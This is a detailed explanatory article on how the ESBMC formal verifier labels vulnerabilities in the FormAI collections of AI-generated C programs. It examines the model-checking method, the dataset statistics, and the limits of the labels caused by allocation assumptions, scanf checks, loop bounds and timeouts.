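# Norbert Tihanyi's use of the ESBMC formal verifier to judge AI-generated code

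## How does ESBMC judge a program that an AI has written?

Norbert Tihanyi, Lucas Cordeiro and several colleagues have published two large collections of C programs written by language models: FormAI (2023), with 112,000 programs, and FormAI-v2 (2024), with 331,000. Each program is labelled with the errors, if any, that ESBMC found in it. ESBMC, the Efficient SMT-based Context-Bounded Model Checker, is an open-source verifier that treats source code as a mathematical object and searches for an execution that breaks a rule, such as the rule against writing past the end of an array. C largely leaves it to the programmer to prevent such errors, and it remains common in embedded devices and security-critical systems.

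Tihanyi works at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest. According to Researchr's profile *Norbert Tihanyi*, he previously worked for the Hungarian NSA and NATO as a cryptanalyst and security engineer. Cordeiro, of the University of Manchester, is one of the people publishing the labels and also the founding and lead developer of ESBMC, the tool that produces them. In *ESBMC*, a survey of the tool's history, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) disclose his role as developer and his part in founding the verification company VeriBee as conflicts of interest.

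Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023), in *The FormAI Dataset*, set out to measure how likely a language model's first answer to a simple request is to contain a vulnerability, and which mistakes are typical. They did not measure whether the programs did what the prompt asked, and some prompts, such as one for a board game "in an artistic style", have no correct output to compare with. ESBMC detects property violations, which are breaches of the rules it checks. The team calls all of these vulnerabilities, whether or not an attacker could exploit them.

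### From source code to a formula

ESBMC checks a program without running it, using a method called bounded model checking. An ordinary test covers one input, while bounded model checking covers all inputs at once, but only for executions up to a chosen length. ESBMC turns the program and the rule into a single logical formula that has a solution exactly when some execution within the limit breaks the rule.

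The translation begins with a control-flow graph. Each node is a block of instructions with one entry and one exit, and each edge leads to a block that execution may reach next. Dantas and colleagues describe ESBMC's version of this stage as a "GOTO program", in which jumps replace all loops and branches. A formula has to be finite, so ESBMC unrolls the loops by copying the body of each one a fixed number of times, called the bound, k.

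Next, ESBMC renames the variables. The C instruction x = x + 1 would be false as an equation, because no number equals itself plus one. ESBMC therefore gives x a new name at each assignment, so the instruction becomes x₂ = x₁ + 1, which can be true. Compiler programmers call this static single assignment form. Where two branches meet, ESBMC adds another new name and sets its value from one branch or the other, depending on the condition, so one formula can cover both paths.

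The result describes a transition system. A state consists of the program counter, which marks the current place in the code, and the values of all variables. A transition is a step that the program can take from one state to the next. Tihanyi and colleagues then write the whole problem as:

BMC(k) = I(s₁) ∧ [T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ)] ∧ [¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ)]

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". I(s₁) requires s₁ to be a legitimate starting state. Each T(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) requires that the program can really move from state sᵢ to state sᵢ₊₁ in one step. Together these parts admit only true executions of the program and exclude arbitrary lists of states. The formula φ(s) holds when state s respects the property under examination, so ¬φ(s) holds when s violates it. The "or" is there because one bad state anywhere along the way is enough. (In the follow-up paper, Tihanyi, Bisztray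 and colleagues (2024), in *How secure is AI-generated Code*, call the starting state s₀ but still begin the transitions at s₁. Taken literally, that disconnects the start from everything after it; the 2023 version is the one to use.)

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver then looks for values that make the formula true. It handles arithmetic, arrays, and integers stored as a fixed number of bits, as well as the true-or-false variables that a plain satisfiability solver is limited to. ESBMC uses existing solvers such as Z3 and Bitwuzla, and translates the formula into the form the chosen one accepts. If the solver finds a solution, ESBMC uses the variables' values to build a counterexample, a sequence of states that ends in the violation. If the solver proves that no solution exists, no execution within the bound violates the property.

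### A program that adds two numbers

For the example in their 2023 paper, Tihanyi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, for a C program that adds two numbers. It wrote a few lines that read two integers, num1 and num2, from the keyboard, store their sum, and print it. The program works for everyday numbers.

On common machines, a C integer occupies 32 bits and can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. With overflow checking switched on, ESBMC automatically adds a rule that the result of the addition must stay within that range, so nobody has to write a specification.

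Much simplified, the formula for this program has three states. In s₁ the program is at its start. The step to s₂ gives num1 an arbitrary 32-bit value, since a user may type anything, and the step to s₃ does the same for num2. At s₃, just before the addition, the property φ is

−2,147,483,648 ≤ num1 + num2 ≤ 2,147,483,647.

The solver has to find two integers within the range whose true sum falls outside it, and many such pairs exist. The paper's example is 2,147,483,647 and 1. Their sum is one more than the type can hold, so the stored result wraps around to −2,147,483,648. The program has no loop, so even the smallest bound covers it completely. If GPT-3.5 had made the program reject every input above one million or below minus one million, ESBMC would have added those conditions to the formula. No pair of numbers could then have satisfied it, and ESBMC would have reported no overflow.

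ESBMC 7.2.0 produced a counterexample. The paper's excerpt shows the violated property ("arithmetic overflow on add"), the function (main), the line number of the addition (8) and the message "VERIFICATION FAILED". It omits the input values that a complete counterexample includes. Tihanyi and colleagues claim that such evidence rules out false positives, which needs to be examined separately.

They then asked GPT-3.5 for a secure version, without naming the flaw. The model added a check that the user had typed a number, but the overflow remained. GPT-4 did the same in the 2024 paper, where ESBMC 7.6.1 reported three violations: the same overflow, and a buffer overflow at each of the two calls to scanf, the C function that reads the input.

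Tihanyi and colleagues add that GPT-4 failed even when they told it to avoid integer overflow, but the code they reproduce does not support this. It compares the second number with the largest integer minus the first when the first is positive, and with the smallest integer minus the first when the first is negative. This standard check is correct and prevents overflow if it runs before the addition, but the paper does not show where GPT-4 put it.

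### Verdicts and kinds of error

ESBMC's answer for a whole program falls into one of four classes. The shares below are for FormAI-v2, as Tihanyi and colleagues report them.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | ESBMC found at least one violation, with a counterexample | 62.07% |
| Successful | The search finished without finding a violation | 8.27% |
| Unknown | Time ran out before the search finished, with no violation found | 26.99% |
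| Error | ESBMC or one of its components could not process the program | 2.67% |

"Failed" therefore means that ESBMC found a problem in the program. "Successful" means only that it found none of the problems it checked for, as far as it searched. In the 2023 data files, the team labelled such programs "NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k" rather than "safe".

The 2024 paper lists 33 kinds of error in five groups. Twelve are dereference failures, in which a program uses a pointer that points to nothing, to memory the program has already released, or outside the intended object. Eleven are arithmetic overflows, four of them in floating-point operations. Three are buffer overflows, one for each of the input functions scanf, fscanf and sscanf. Three involve array bounds, and the remaining four are miscellaneous errors, including division by zero and the use of an invalid file pointer.

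Two of the 33 kinds of violation make up about two thirds of the 765,366 that ESBMC reported in FormAI-v2. There were 289,548 dereferences of a null pointer (a pointer to nothing) and 214,255 buffer overflows on scanf. Any doubt about how ESBMC treats either kind therefore applies to a large share of the labels.

The team also matched each kind of error by hand to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered public catalogue of software flaws. A null-pointer dereference, for instance, is CWE-476. They kept ESBMC's descriptions as the main labels because one violation can correspond to several CWE entries, and overflows in addition and division share the same CWE number.

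### How the team made the collections

A language model that repeatedly receives the same request for a C program tends to return the same few exercises. To avoid this, Tihanyi and colleagues wrote a prompt with two gaps, one for the type of program and one for the style. They had 200 types, such as a QR code reader, a Wi-Fi signal analyser and a pixel art generator, and 100 styles, such as "excited", "relaxed" and "mathematical", which gave 20,000 combinations. In every prompt, they also asked for creativity and at least 50 lines of code that compiles and runs, and told the model not to apologise instead of writing a program.

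Every answer then had to compile with GCC, the GNU C compiler. More than 90% of GPT-3.5's programs did, and most of the others lacked the line that includes a standard library's header file. The team did not check whether the programs were well written. The 112,000 programs it kept average 79 lines, and generating them took a day and cost about 200 dollars.

For FormAI-v2 the team kept the prompt and added eight more models. The contributions are uneven, partly because some models cost much more to run than others:

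| Model | Programs | Verdict "failed", after removal of near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78,000 | 65.07% |
| Falcon-180B | 72,000 | 62.07% |
| Gemma-7B | 47,000 | 67.01% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40,000 | 57.14% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 40,000 | 63.91% |
| Llama2-13B | 20,000 | 51.30% |
| Code Llama 13B | 12,000 | 52.71% |
| Falcon2-11B | 12,000 | 63.16% |
| Mistral-7B | 10,000 | 62.08% |

The 331,000 programs came from 20,000 possible prompts, so many could have been near-duplicates. Tihanyi and colleagues used NiCad, a tool that detects copied code, to remove programs that differed from another by no more than about 10%, even if the variables had been renamed. This removed 20,469 programs and left 310,531. Gemma-7B produced the most repetitive code and lost more than a fifth of its programs, while Falcon2-11B lost 0.3%. The team kept programs that differed by more than about 10% because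 a small change in code can introduce or remove a flaw.

The last step was to label the violations. For each one, the 2023 files list the program's name, the type of error, the function and the line. FormAI-v2 adds the chain of function calls that led to the violation, the five lines of code on either side of it, and two measures of the program's size and complexity. One program can have many labels, and the FormAI-v2 programs in which ESBMC found any violation have 3.97 on average.

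### Why ESBMC, and what it found

Several bounded model checkers can read C programs. In the conference version of *The FormAI Dataset*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues justify choosing ESBMC by the results of SV-COMP 2023, a yearly competition in which verifiers work through thousands of programs under equal conditions. They write that ESBMC solved more tasks than any other entrant when given 10 to 30 seconds per program. This was a sensible criterion for the first collection, because they allowed 30 seconds per program, so that the whole set would take at most 1.2 days on their 32-core machine.

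That reason fits the second collection less well. The team raised the time limit to 500 seconds and switched on k-induction, a method that tries to extend a bounded result to executions of any length, but gave the same reason as before. ESBMC's lead at 30 seconds may not hold at 500. Dantas and colleagues report that ESBMC came fourth of 30 verifiers overall in 2024, and they concede that CPAchecker and Ultimate Automizer are stronger at deciding whether a program can reach a given error state. This doesn't make ESBMC a poor choice, but the competition result is better evidence of its speed on short tasks than support for the 2024 set-up.

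In the first collection, ESBMC found violations in 57,389 of the 112,000 programs, which Tihanyi and colleagues report as at least 51.24%. The 112,000 include 5,861 programs that ESBMC never classified, mostly because it crashed on them; among the 106,138 that it did classify, the rate is 54%. In FormAI-v2, ESBMC found violations in 192,757 of 310,531 programs, or at least 62.07%. The percentages are given as minimums because ESBMC ran out of time on some programs, and some of those probably contain violations too. Calling them minimums assumes that the violations already counted are real.

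The ranking of the models is less certain than the two decimal places suggest, because ESBMC could not reach a verdict on many programs. It found faults in 57% of GPT-4o-mini's programs and 67% of Gemma-7B's, but the verdict was unknown for another 37% of GPT-4o-mini's and 16% of Gemma-7B's. If most of the unknown programs were faulty, GPT-4o-mini would rank below Gemma-7B.

GPT-3.5-turbo's own rate rose from 51.24% in the first collection to 65.07% in the second, so the overall rise from 51% to 62% does not show that the added models write worse code than it does. The model's name and the prompt stayed the same, but the selection of programs changed and, most importantly, so did how long and how deeply ESBMC searched.

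## Why trust a verifier's labels over those of static analysers or language models?

Tihanyi and colleagues justify their labels by the purpose of their collections, which is to train or test vulnerability detectors. Such data needs true positives, meaning that a program labelled "vulnerable" must contain the flaw. People cannot label hundreds of thousands of programs by hand, so labels usually come from code patches, machine-learning models or static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns or data flows in source code without running it. All of these make mistakes, whereas the team argues that a counterexample from ESBMC proves that the error exists.

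Dantas and colleagues accordingly call ESBMC a large-scale "oracle" for FormAI, the software-testing term for an authority that decides what the right answer is. (They also credit FormAI's 112,000 programs to seven language models; GPT-3.5 wrote them all.)

Hand labelling is too slow for a dataset the size of FormAI-v2. For *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025), two people judged each of 364 warnings from static analysers. The work took about 100 person-hours, or 16 minutes per warning. At that pace, the 765,366 violations in FormAI-v2 would take one person about 100 working years. The 364 warnings came from large projects such as the Linux kernel, so short programs would go faster, but labelling them all by hand would still take too long.

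### How other collections get their labels

Tihanyi and colleagues compare FormAI with seven earlier collections, mostly of C and C++ code:

| Collection | Size | Source of the labels | Share labelled vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 188,636 functions | Patches | 100% |
| Draper | 1,274,366 functions | Static analysers | 5.62% |
| SARD | 100,883 programs | Deliberate flaws, static analysers, hand labelling | 100% |
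| Juliet | 106,075 programs | Deliberate flaws | 100% |
| Devign | 27,544 functions | Machine learning (2023 paper) or hand labelling (2024 paper) | 46.05% |
| REVEAL | 22,734 functions | Patches | 9.85% |
| DiverseVul | 379,241 functions | Patches | 7.02% |

Patch-based labelling treats every function changed by a vulnerability-fixing patch as vulnerable. But programmers often tidy up neighbouring code in the same patch, so some of those functions were harmless.

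Draper is the team's main example of weak labelling. Its creators had no labels for the functions they took from GitHub and the Debian Linux distribution, so they ran three static analysers, Clang, Cppcheck and Flawfinder. According to Tihanyi and colleagues, Draper's creators do not mention whether anyone then checked the results for false positives.

Such a check can matter a great deal, because only 45 (12%) of the 364 hand-labelled warnings from the analysers CodeQL, Infer and Cppcheck were real bugs. The rate is probably better on new code, because the developers of the Linux kernel and similar projects have been fixing real bugs for years while the false alarms remain. In their 2024 paper, Tihanyi and colleagues blame false alarms on the analysers' reliance on pattern recognition "without a solid mathematical foundation". This is too sweeping, because Infer builds on separation logic,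 a formal method for reasoning about memory.

The table gives less reason to distrust the other kinds of label. Its only example of labelling by machine learning was Devign, which the 2024 version lists as labelled by hand. Juliet's labels are about as certain as labels can be, since its creators inserted each flaw on purpose. The team objects to Juliet because its code is artificial; five of C's 32 keywords never appear in it.

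ESBMC could not have relabelled the five existing collections of real code, because it can only check programs that compile. These collections consist of functions without the code they depend on, so they do not compile.

### What a counterexample proves

In 2023, Tihanyi and colleagues wrote that bounded model checking could not introduce false positives into their data, and that a "failed" verdict makes it 100% certain that the program violates a property. In the 2024 paper, they claim only that the technique "minimizes false positives". They do not explain the change, but the softer wording is right.

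When the SMT solver finds a solution, it proves only that the formula has one. The solution corresponds to a real error in the C program only if ESBMC translated the program correctly and its assumptions about C, the standard library and the computer hold.

While labelling the first collection, the team found seven bugs in ESBMC, including errors in translating programs and invalid equations passed to the solver. They reported seventeen with the second, including faults in the check for unsigned overflow and in the implementation of k-induction. By the time each paper appeared, ESBMC's developers had fixed all of the first seven and thirteen of the seventeen. Tihanyi and colleagues present these finds as a bonus, since varied programs are good for testing verifiers, but they do not report how many labels the bugs affected. A bug in an overflow check can make ESBMC give a program a false label,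 rather than just leave it unlabelled as a crash would.

Library functions can also cause errors because ESBMC replaces them with simplified models. When a program called gets, an input function known for buffer overflows, ESBMC correctly reported a violation but often gave its location as a library file instead of the program. The team left these reports out of the 2023 labels because wrong line numbers would mislead a machine-learning model trained on them.

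### When memory allocation fails

Null-pointer dereferences make up 37.83% of the violations in FormAI-v2, and many may depend on ESBMC's assumption that any memory allocation can fail. A C program reserves memory with the function malloc, which returns a null pointer if it cannot find enough. According to ESBMC's *Memory Model and Pointer Safety*, the assumption is on by default, so ESBMC flags code that uses malloc's result without checking it. The option --force-malloc-success turns the assumption off, but neither of the commands the team published for labelling the collections includes it.

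In an example from ESBMC's README, a short program allocates two arrays of 128 integers each. In the counterexample, the first allocation succeeds, the second returns null, and the program then writes through the null pointer. An older page of ESBMC's documentation confirms that the null value stands for a failed allocation. The failed request is for 512 bytes, which an ordinary desktop computer almost never refuses.

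CBMC, the verifier from which ESBMC's developers split off in 2008, long made the opposite assumption, that malloc never fails. CBMC's *How does malloc work?* describes this as the default model, but Debian's manual page for CBMC lists malloc failure among the standard checks from version 6.0 onwards. CBMC's *Property checking* contains a tiny program that reserves space for one integer and writes to it without checking that malloc succeeded. CBMC passes this program when malloc always succeeds and fails it when malloc may return null. Someone who upgraded CBMC could therefore have seen the verdict on an unchanged program turn from success to failure.

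A verifier can reasonably assume either that malloc may fail or that it always succeeds. C allows malloc to return null, and a small embedded device can run out of memory, so the missing check is a real defect. But the counterexample shows an error that happens if allocation fails, which is unlikely on many machines. Tihanyi and colleagues do not separate these cases from null pointers that arise in other ways, such as when the program itself sets a pointer to null.

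The assumption also affects the language models' results unevenly. Gemma-7B's programs have about 1.6 null-pointer violations each, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4o-mini's. If many of these violations stem from unchecked allocations, part of the gap between the two models reflects how often each one uses malloc.

### What counts as a buffer overflow on scanf

Another 27.99% of the violations are buffer overflows on scanf. Griffith University's *String overflows with scanf* explains that when scanf reads text without a maximum width, a user can always type more than the buffer holds. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

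When scanf reads an integer on common machines, it writes exactly four bytes, however many digits the user types, so it cannot write past the end of the variable. Yet in the two-number program, ESBMC reported a buffer overflow at both scanf calls, each of which reads one integer.

Such calls do have a problem, because the C standard does not define what happens if the number is too large for the variable, but this problem is not a buffer overflow. The CERT C standard, a widely used set of secure-coding rules, advises against such calls in its recommendation INT05-C, which the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University rates as medium in severity. Qt's *CertC INT05*, which reproduces the recommendation, adds that ignoring it seldom leads to a security vulnerability but can easily result in lost or misinterpreted data.

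Neither ESBMC's README nor its page on memory safety defines the scanf check, which may flag a missing width, a number out of range, or something else. The scanf violations therefore range from dangerous reads of text to reads of single integers, in unknown proportions. This uncertainty matters most for GPT-4o-mini, where scanf accounts for 42.60% of all violations, compared with 8.57% for Llama2-13B.

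Many programs have several violations, and one real violation is enough to justify a "failed" verdict, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of those verdicts are wrong.

A reader needs the full counterexample to settle such doubts. Tihanyi and colleagues don't print one for the two-number program in which GPT-4's overflow check supposedly failed, so they may even have misjudged a correct program.

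### Violations and vulnerabilities

Even a correctly reported violation may not be a vulnerability in the usual sense of a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Tihanyi and colleagues acknowledge that other collections concentrate on exploitable flaws, while ESBMC also reports safety problems, which can cause failures without anyone intending them. They add that an attacker may need several weaknesses together. For example, an attacker may be able to write outside a buffer only because a program both uses a risky function such as scanf and fails to validate its input.

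If a program only adds two numbers that its user types in, an integer overflow produces a wrong sum and nothing else. The same overflow could be serious in a server that calculates a buffer's size from numbers in a network message, because the sender could make the buffer too small for the data that follows. FormAI's programs are standalone exercises with no users or network, so nobody can say which of their violations an attacker could reach.

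ESBMC deals with this uncertainty by letting inputs take any value. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a comparison of AI-written and human C++ code, switched off the check for division by zero "to avoid false positives from unconstrained inputs". It kept the check for signed overflow, even though unconstrained inputs cause the same problem there, and overflows made up 641 of the 1,103 "failed" verdicts on its plain code.

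Unconstrained inputs are a reasonable choice for training a detector of memory and arithmetic errors, since good C code should cope with any input. They are a poor basis for estimating how much AI-written code an attacker could exploit. They also make the labels less suitable for grading other tools, because an analyser that assumes malloc succeeds would be penalised for not reporting errors it is designed to exclude.

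### A test against expert labels

The FormAI papers do not compare ESBMC's verdicts with human judgement. *CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison on a small scale. Tihanyi and Cordeiro co-wrote the paper, so the test is not independent of ESBMC, but its labels are independent because security experts wrote the 250 C programs by hand and decided what was wrong with each. The programs average 42 lines and cover 25 CWE categories, each with six programs that contain exactly one flaw and four that contain none, for a total of 150 flawed programs and 100 clean ones.

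Dubniczky and colleagues ran 13 static analysers, two formal verifiers (ESBMC and CBMC) and ten language models on the programs. These are some of the results:

| Tool | Flaws found | False positives | Share of reports that were correct | Clean programs flagged (of 100) | CASTLE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 53 | 32 | 62% | 9 | 661 |
| CBMC | 18 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 536 |
| CodeQL | 45 | 49 | 48% | 21 | 634 |
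| SonarQube | 43 | 135 | 24% | 32 | 511 |
| Cppcheck | 19 | 9 | 68% | 0 | 406 |
| Clang Analyzer | 13 | 2 | 87% | 1 | 381 |
| Splint | 23 | 1,027 | 2% | 64 | −598 |
| GPT-o3 Mini | 126 | 73 | 63% | 40 | 977 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 148 | 166 | 47% | 59 | 956 |
| GPT-4o | 136 | 116 | 54% | 55 | 954 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 83 | 337 | 20% | 78 | 417 |

The counts are more reliable than the scores. A tool gets five points for finding a flaw, up to five more if that type of flaw ranks high among the 25 most dangerous, and two for reporting nothing on a clean program. It loses a point for each false positive. CBMC found 18 flaws and correctly reported nothing on 100 clean programs, which can earn at most 380 points, yet its published score is 536. The language models' counts contain a smaller discrepancy. GPT-o3 Mini is listed as finding 126 flaws and missing 36, a total of 162, although only 150 programs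 have a flaw.

ESBMC's 32 false positives are hard to reconcile with the 2023 claim. Dubniczky and colleagues write that a bounded model checker cannot in theory produce false positives unless it has bugs or "reports esoteric scenarios". They submitted some of the cases to ESBMC's developers as bugs. One report concerns an assumption about a program's command-line arguments.

Some of the 32 reports counted as false may be correct by ESBMC's own rules. CASTLE counts a report as false if it differs from the flaw that the experts had in mind, so reporting an unchecked allocation in a program about something else would count against ESBMC, even though the allocation breaks one of its rules. ESBMC reported flaws in only nine of the 100 clean programs. That figure is more relevant to a collection that labels whole programs as vulnerable or not, and it is far better than that of the leading language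 models.

A larger share of Cppcheck's and Clang Analyzer's reports was correct than of ESBMC's. Cppcheck flagged no clean program, and Clang Analyzer flagged one. These are also two of the three tools behind Draper's labels, which the team uses as its example of labels not to trust. The 2018 versions may have behaved differently, and such tools raise many more false alarms on the Linux kernel than on a 42-line exercise. But on code closer in size to FormAI's programs, ESBMC's advantage over these two analysers was that it found about three to four times as many flaws. CodeQL found almost as many as ESBMC but raised more false alarms.

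### Language models as judges

In 2023, the case against using a language model to label code rested mainly on GPT-3.5. Tihanyi and colleagues cite an experiment by Yiannis Charalambous, Tihanyi and others in which GPT-3.5 repaired errors efficiently once it had ESBMC's output. They add that GPT-3.5 struggled to identify the specific flaw when asked to find vulnerabilities unaided, especially if there was more than one. The usefulness of ESBMC's output to GPT-3.5 is good evidence that its reports locate something definite in the code, but it does not establish that every report describes a danger in practice.

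By early 2025, when Dubniczky and colleagues tested ten language models, the models' weakness had shifted from missing flaws to raising false alarms. GPT-o3 Mini found more than twice as many flaws as ESBMC, and DeepSeek R1 found nearly all of them, though part of their lead comes from categories ESBMC does not check, such as hard-coded passwords. But GPT-o3 Mini also flagged 40 of the 100 clean programs.

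The instructions probably encouraged over-reporting, because they told each model that it would gain five points for a vulnerability and lose one for a false positive. Under that scoring, a model raises its expected score by reporting anything with more than a one-in-six chance of being real. A model that labels training data should have the opposite incentive, so the test does not show how precise these models could have been.

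The models also struggled with long programs. When Dubniczky and colleagues merged several clean programs into one of more than 400 lines, the models tended to report nonexistent flaws. When the researchers inserted a single real flaw, most models failed to find it reliably. The researchers describe this trial as preliminary and give no figures. FormAI-v2's programs average 86 lines, which is much closer to the length of the short exercises that the models handled well.

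Much stronger models have since replaced all ten, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to how many flaws a current model would find or how often it would raise a false alarm. GPT-3.5's failures are also no longer a reason to rule out language models as judges.

ESBMC still has the advantage of supplying evidence with each verdict. A language model's statement that line 8 can overflow is an opinion until someone checks it. A counterexample gives the values and the path that lead to the error, so a sceptic can examine the assumptions behind it, as with the failed allocation of 512 bytes. A language model can offer comparable evidence if it produces an input that makes the program fail when run. It can also call a verifier. ESBMC's developers now provide a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with commands for verifying and auditing code.

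## What do loop bounds, timeouts and unchecked flaws hide?

ESBMC follows a loop only as far as its bound, so it can miss an error that occurs later. This C code reserves an array for two numbers and then tries to store three:

```
int a[2];
for (int i = 0; i <= 2; i++)
    a[i] = 0;
```

Array indices in C start at zero. The first two passes through the loop correctly write to a[0] and a[1], but the third writes to a[2], outside the array. If ESBMC unrolls the loop only once or twice, its formula doesn't include the third pass and so contains no error. ESBMC needs a bound of three to find this mistake, and a bound of 101 to find the same mistake with an array of 100 numbers.

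Rocha, Ismail and colleagues (2015), in *Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants*, describe two ways to treat the missing passes. A verifier can add an "unwinding assertion", which checks that the loop has ended and reports a failure if it has not. It can instead add an "unwinding assumption", which limits the formula to executions in which the loop has ended. The assumption can hide errors in the code after the loop as well as in the missing passes. The loop above always makes three passes, so with a bound of one, no execution satisfies the assumption, and ESBMC cannot find errors in any of the code that follows the loop.

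For the first FormAI collection, the team set the loop bound to one, so the label "NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k" does not rule out flaws in later passes through a loop. Their command does not turn unwinding assertions off, but they do not explain what they did with any reports from them. In the 2024 paper, Tihanyi and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of bounded model checking may have led them to under-report the share of vulnerable programs in this collection.

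ESBMC can also miss errors with a loop bound of ten. One of the AI-written programs in *The Illusion of Safety* repeatedly subtracts a divisor from a number and counts the steps. For large inputs, the loop makes more than two billion passes and the counter overflows. ESBMC unrolled ten passes and returned "successful". A sanitizer, a set of checks compiled into a program to report errors as it runs, caught the overflow on three of the eight test inputs. In the same comparison, 99 programs passed ESBMC although the sanitizers found an error. Some of these errors may be divisions by zero, which the researchers had set ESBMC not to check for.

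The 2023 run also allowed only 30 seconds per program. If ESBMC had not finished by then, Tihanyi and colleagues discarded even the violations it had already found. For the 48,749 programs that ESBMC processed but did not label vulnerable, it either did not finish or reported "successful" at a loop bound of one. Neither result rules out an error later in a loop, so the 2023 data give a minimum for the share of faulty programs but no useful maximum.

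### How k-induction extends the search

Raising the bound does not help with every loop. Rocha and colleagues describe a program that takes an arbitrary non-negative integer and subtracts one until it reaches zero. The result is obviously zero, but a bounded model checker would have to copy the loop more than four billion times to cover every 32-bit starting value.

For the second collection, the team therefore switched on k-induction, which adapts mathematical induction to programs. Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole (2017), in *Counterexample-Guided k-Induction for Fast Bug Detection*, describe three checks that ESBMC makes at each bound k, starting from one:

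- The **base case** is ordinary bounded model checking. If it finds a violation within k steps, the program has failed.
- The **forward condition** tests whether any execution can continue beyond the bound. If none can, ESBMC has covered the whole program, and the verdict is "successful".
- The **inductive step** tests whether k steps without a violation can ever lead to a step with one. If they cannot, the verdict is again "successful", however long the program runs.

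If none of the checks settles the matter, ESBMC raises k by one and repeats them. In the notation of the bounded model checking formula, the inductive step looks for a solution to

φ(s₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(sₖ) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬φ(sₖ₊₁).

The requirement I(s₁), that the first state be a valid starting state, no longer applies. The k good states can come from anywhere in an execution, so the result does not depend on how many loop passes came before them.

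Suppose a correct program fills an array of a million numbers, with i running from 0 to 999,999. In the base case, ESBMC confirms that the first write is valid. In the inductive step, it assumes that the write to element i is valid. The loop runs again only if i + 1 is below a million, so the next write is valid too. ESBMC can therefore prove the whole loop safe using one copy of the loop body.

The faulty loop with the two-element array takes longer, because the base case doesn't find the error until the bound reaches three. At bounds of one and two, the forward condition fails because the loop can make another pass, and the inductive step fails because a valid write to a[1] leads to the invalid write to a[2].

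The inductive step can also fail on a correct program. Suppose the million-pass loop counts with i but writes to a[j], and both variables start at zero and rise together. Every write is valid. But the inductive step may begin with i at 0 and j at 999,999, a state the program never reaches, and the next write then falls outside the array. Dantas and colleagues explain that this can be fixed by adding an invariant, a fact that holds on every pass, such as i = j. ESBMC can work out ranges for variables automatically, and they report that this lets it prove up to 7% more programs correct. But separate ranges for i and j would not show that the two are equal.

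When only the inductive step fails, ESBMC does not report a violation, because the step may have started from an unreachable state. It tries a larger k instead, and can run out of time doing so even if the program is correct. An "unknown" verdict can therefore mean either that the program has an error ESBMC did not find or that the program is correct but ESBMC could not prove it.

The time ESBMC needs to find an error is hard to predict from the loop bound. In tests by Gadelha and colleagues, it took 13 seconds to find an error at a bound of 51, more than 22 hours for one at 61, and 43 minutes for one at 1,024. The number of possible states ESBMC had to consider at each step mattered more than the bound. They ran an old version on a desktop computer, so the times would be shorter now, but the results show why a time limit of 500 seconds doesn't correspond to any particular depth.

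In 2024, Tihanyi and colleagues set the time limit at 500 seconds, removed the limit on k, and called the result "unbounded" model checking. In practice, time and memory limited the checks instead of a loop bound. They ran 192 checks at once on a machine with 1.5 terabytes of memory, and they write that a longer time limit would have required more memory than the machine had.

### A trial on 1,000 programs

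The team chose these settings after trying others on 1,000 programs by GPT-4, which they expected to write more complex code. (GPT-4 is not one of the nine models behind FormAI-v2.) These are some of the results:

| Method | Time limit | Failed | Successful | Unknown | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unrolling | 10 s | 399 | 527 | 61 | 13 |
| 1 unrolling | 100 s | 421 | 536 | 30 | 13 |
| 2 unrollings | 100 s | 393 | 496 | 96 | 15 |
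| 3 unrollings | 100 s | 350 | 478 | 158 | 14 |
| 10 unrollings | 1 s | 79 | 224 | 684 | 13 |
| k-induction | 1 s | 336 | 474 | 177 | 13 |
| k-induction | 30 s | 448 | 494 | 45 | 13 |
| k-induction | 300 s | 491 | 471 | 25 | 13 |
| k-induction, no limit on k (final command) | 500 s | 519 | 416 | 65 (with errors) | |

With a fixed time limit, ESBMC found fewer faulty programs when it unrolled loops more times. At 100 seconds, the number fell from 421 with one unrolling to 350 with three, because ESBMC finished fewer of the larger searches. At 1,000 seconds, it still found fewer faulty programs with two unrollings than with one (407 against 428), but more violations in total (1,638 against 1,529). The deeper search evidently found more errors in the programs it could handle and timed out on others.

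*The Illusion of Safety* has a similar result for C++. ESBMC reported 1,103 failures with ten loop unrollings and a 60-second timeout, but only 832 with twenty unrollings and a 120-second timeout.

k-induction avoids this trade-off by starting with a shallow search and going deeper only if it finds nothing. The inductive step itself may have contributed little. When the team ran ESBMC for 30 seconds in a mode that raises the bound gradually without that step, they got exactly the same number of each verdict as with k-induction.

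The final command raised the number of failed programs from 491 to 519, probably because it allowed more time and removed the limit on k. Its check for memory leaks is unlikely to explain the increase. The revised paper does not specify whether the other runs included this check, but an earlier version states that every run in the trial did.

The final command also cut the number of "successful" programs from 471 to 416. More time cannot invalidate a correct proof, so at least 55 of the earlier successes were probably not complete proofs. ESBMC had most likely reached its limit on k without finding an error.

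The trial also gives a rough idea of how much the 2023 settings missed. Those settings unrolled loops once and allowed 30 seconds, so they would probably have found between 399 and 421 failures in these programs. The final command found 98 to 120 more, an increase of 10 to 12 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo's failure rate rose by 14 points between the two collections, and the new settings could account for most of that rise if they affect its programs as they do GPT-4's. The 2023 command also lacked the memory-leak check.

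Longer searches also find more errors in each faulty program. In the trial, the average rose from 2.8 violations per failed program with one second of k-induction to 4.1 with the final command. A line without a label in a "failed" program may therefore still be faulty, which matters for detectors trained on individual lines of code.

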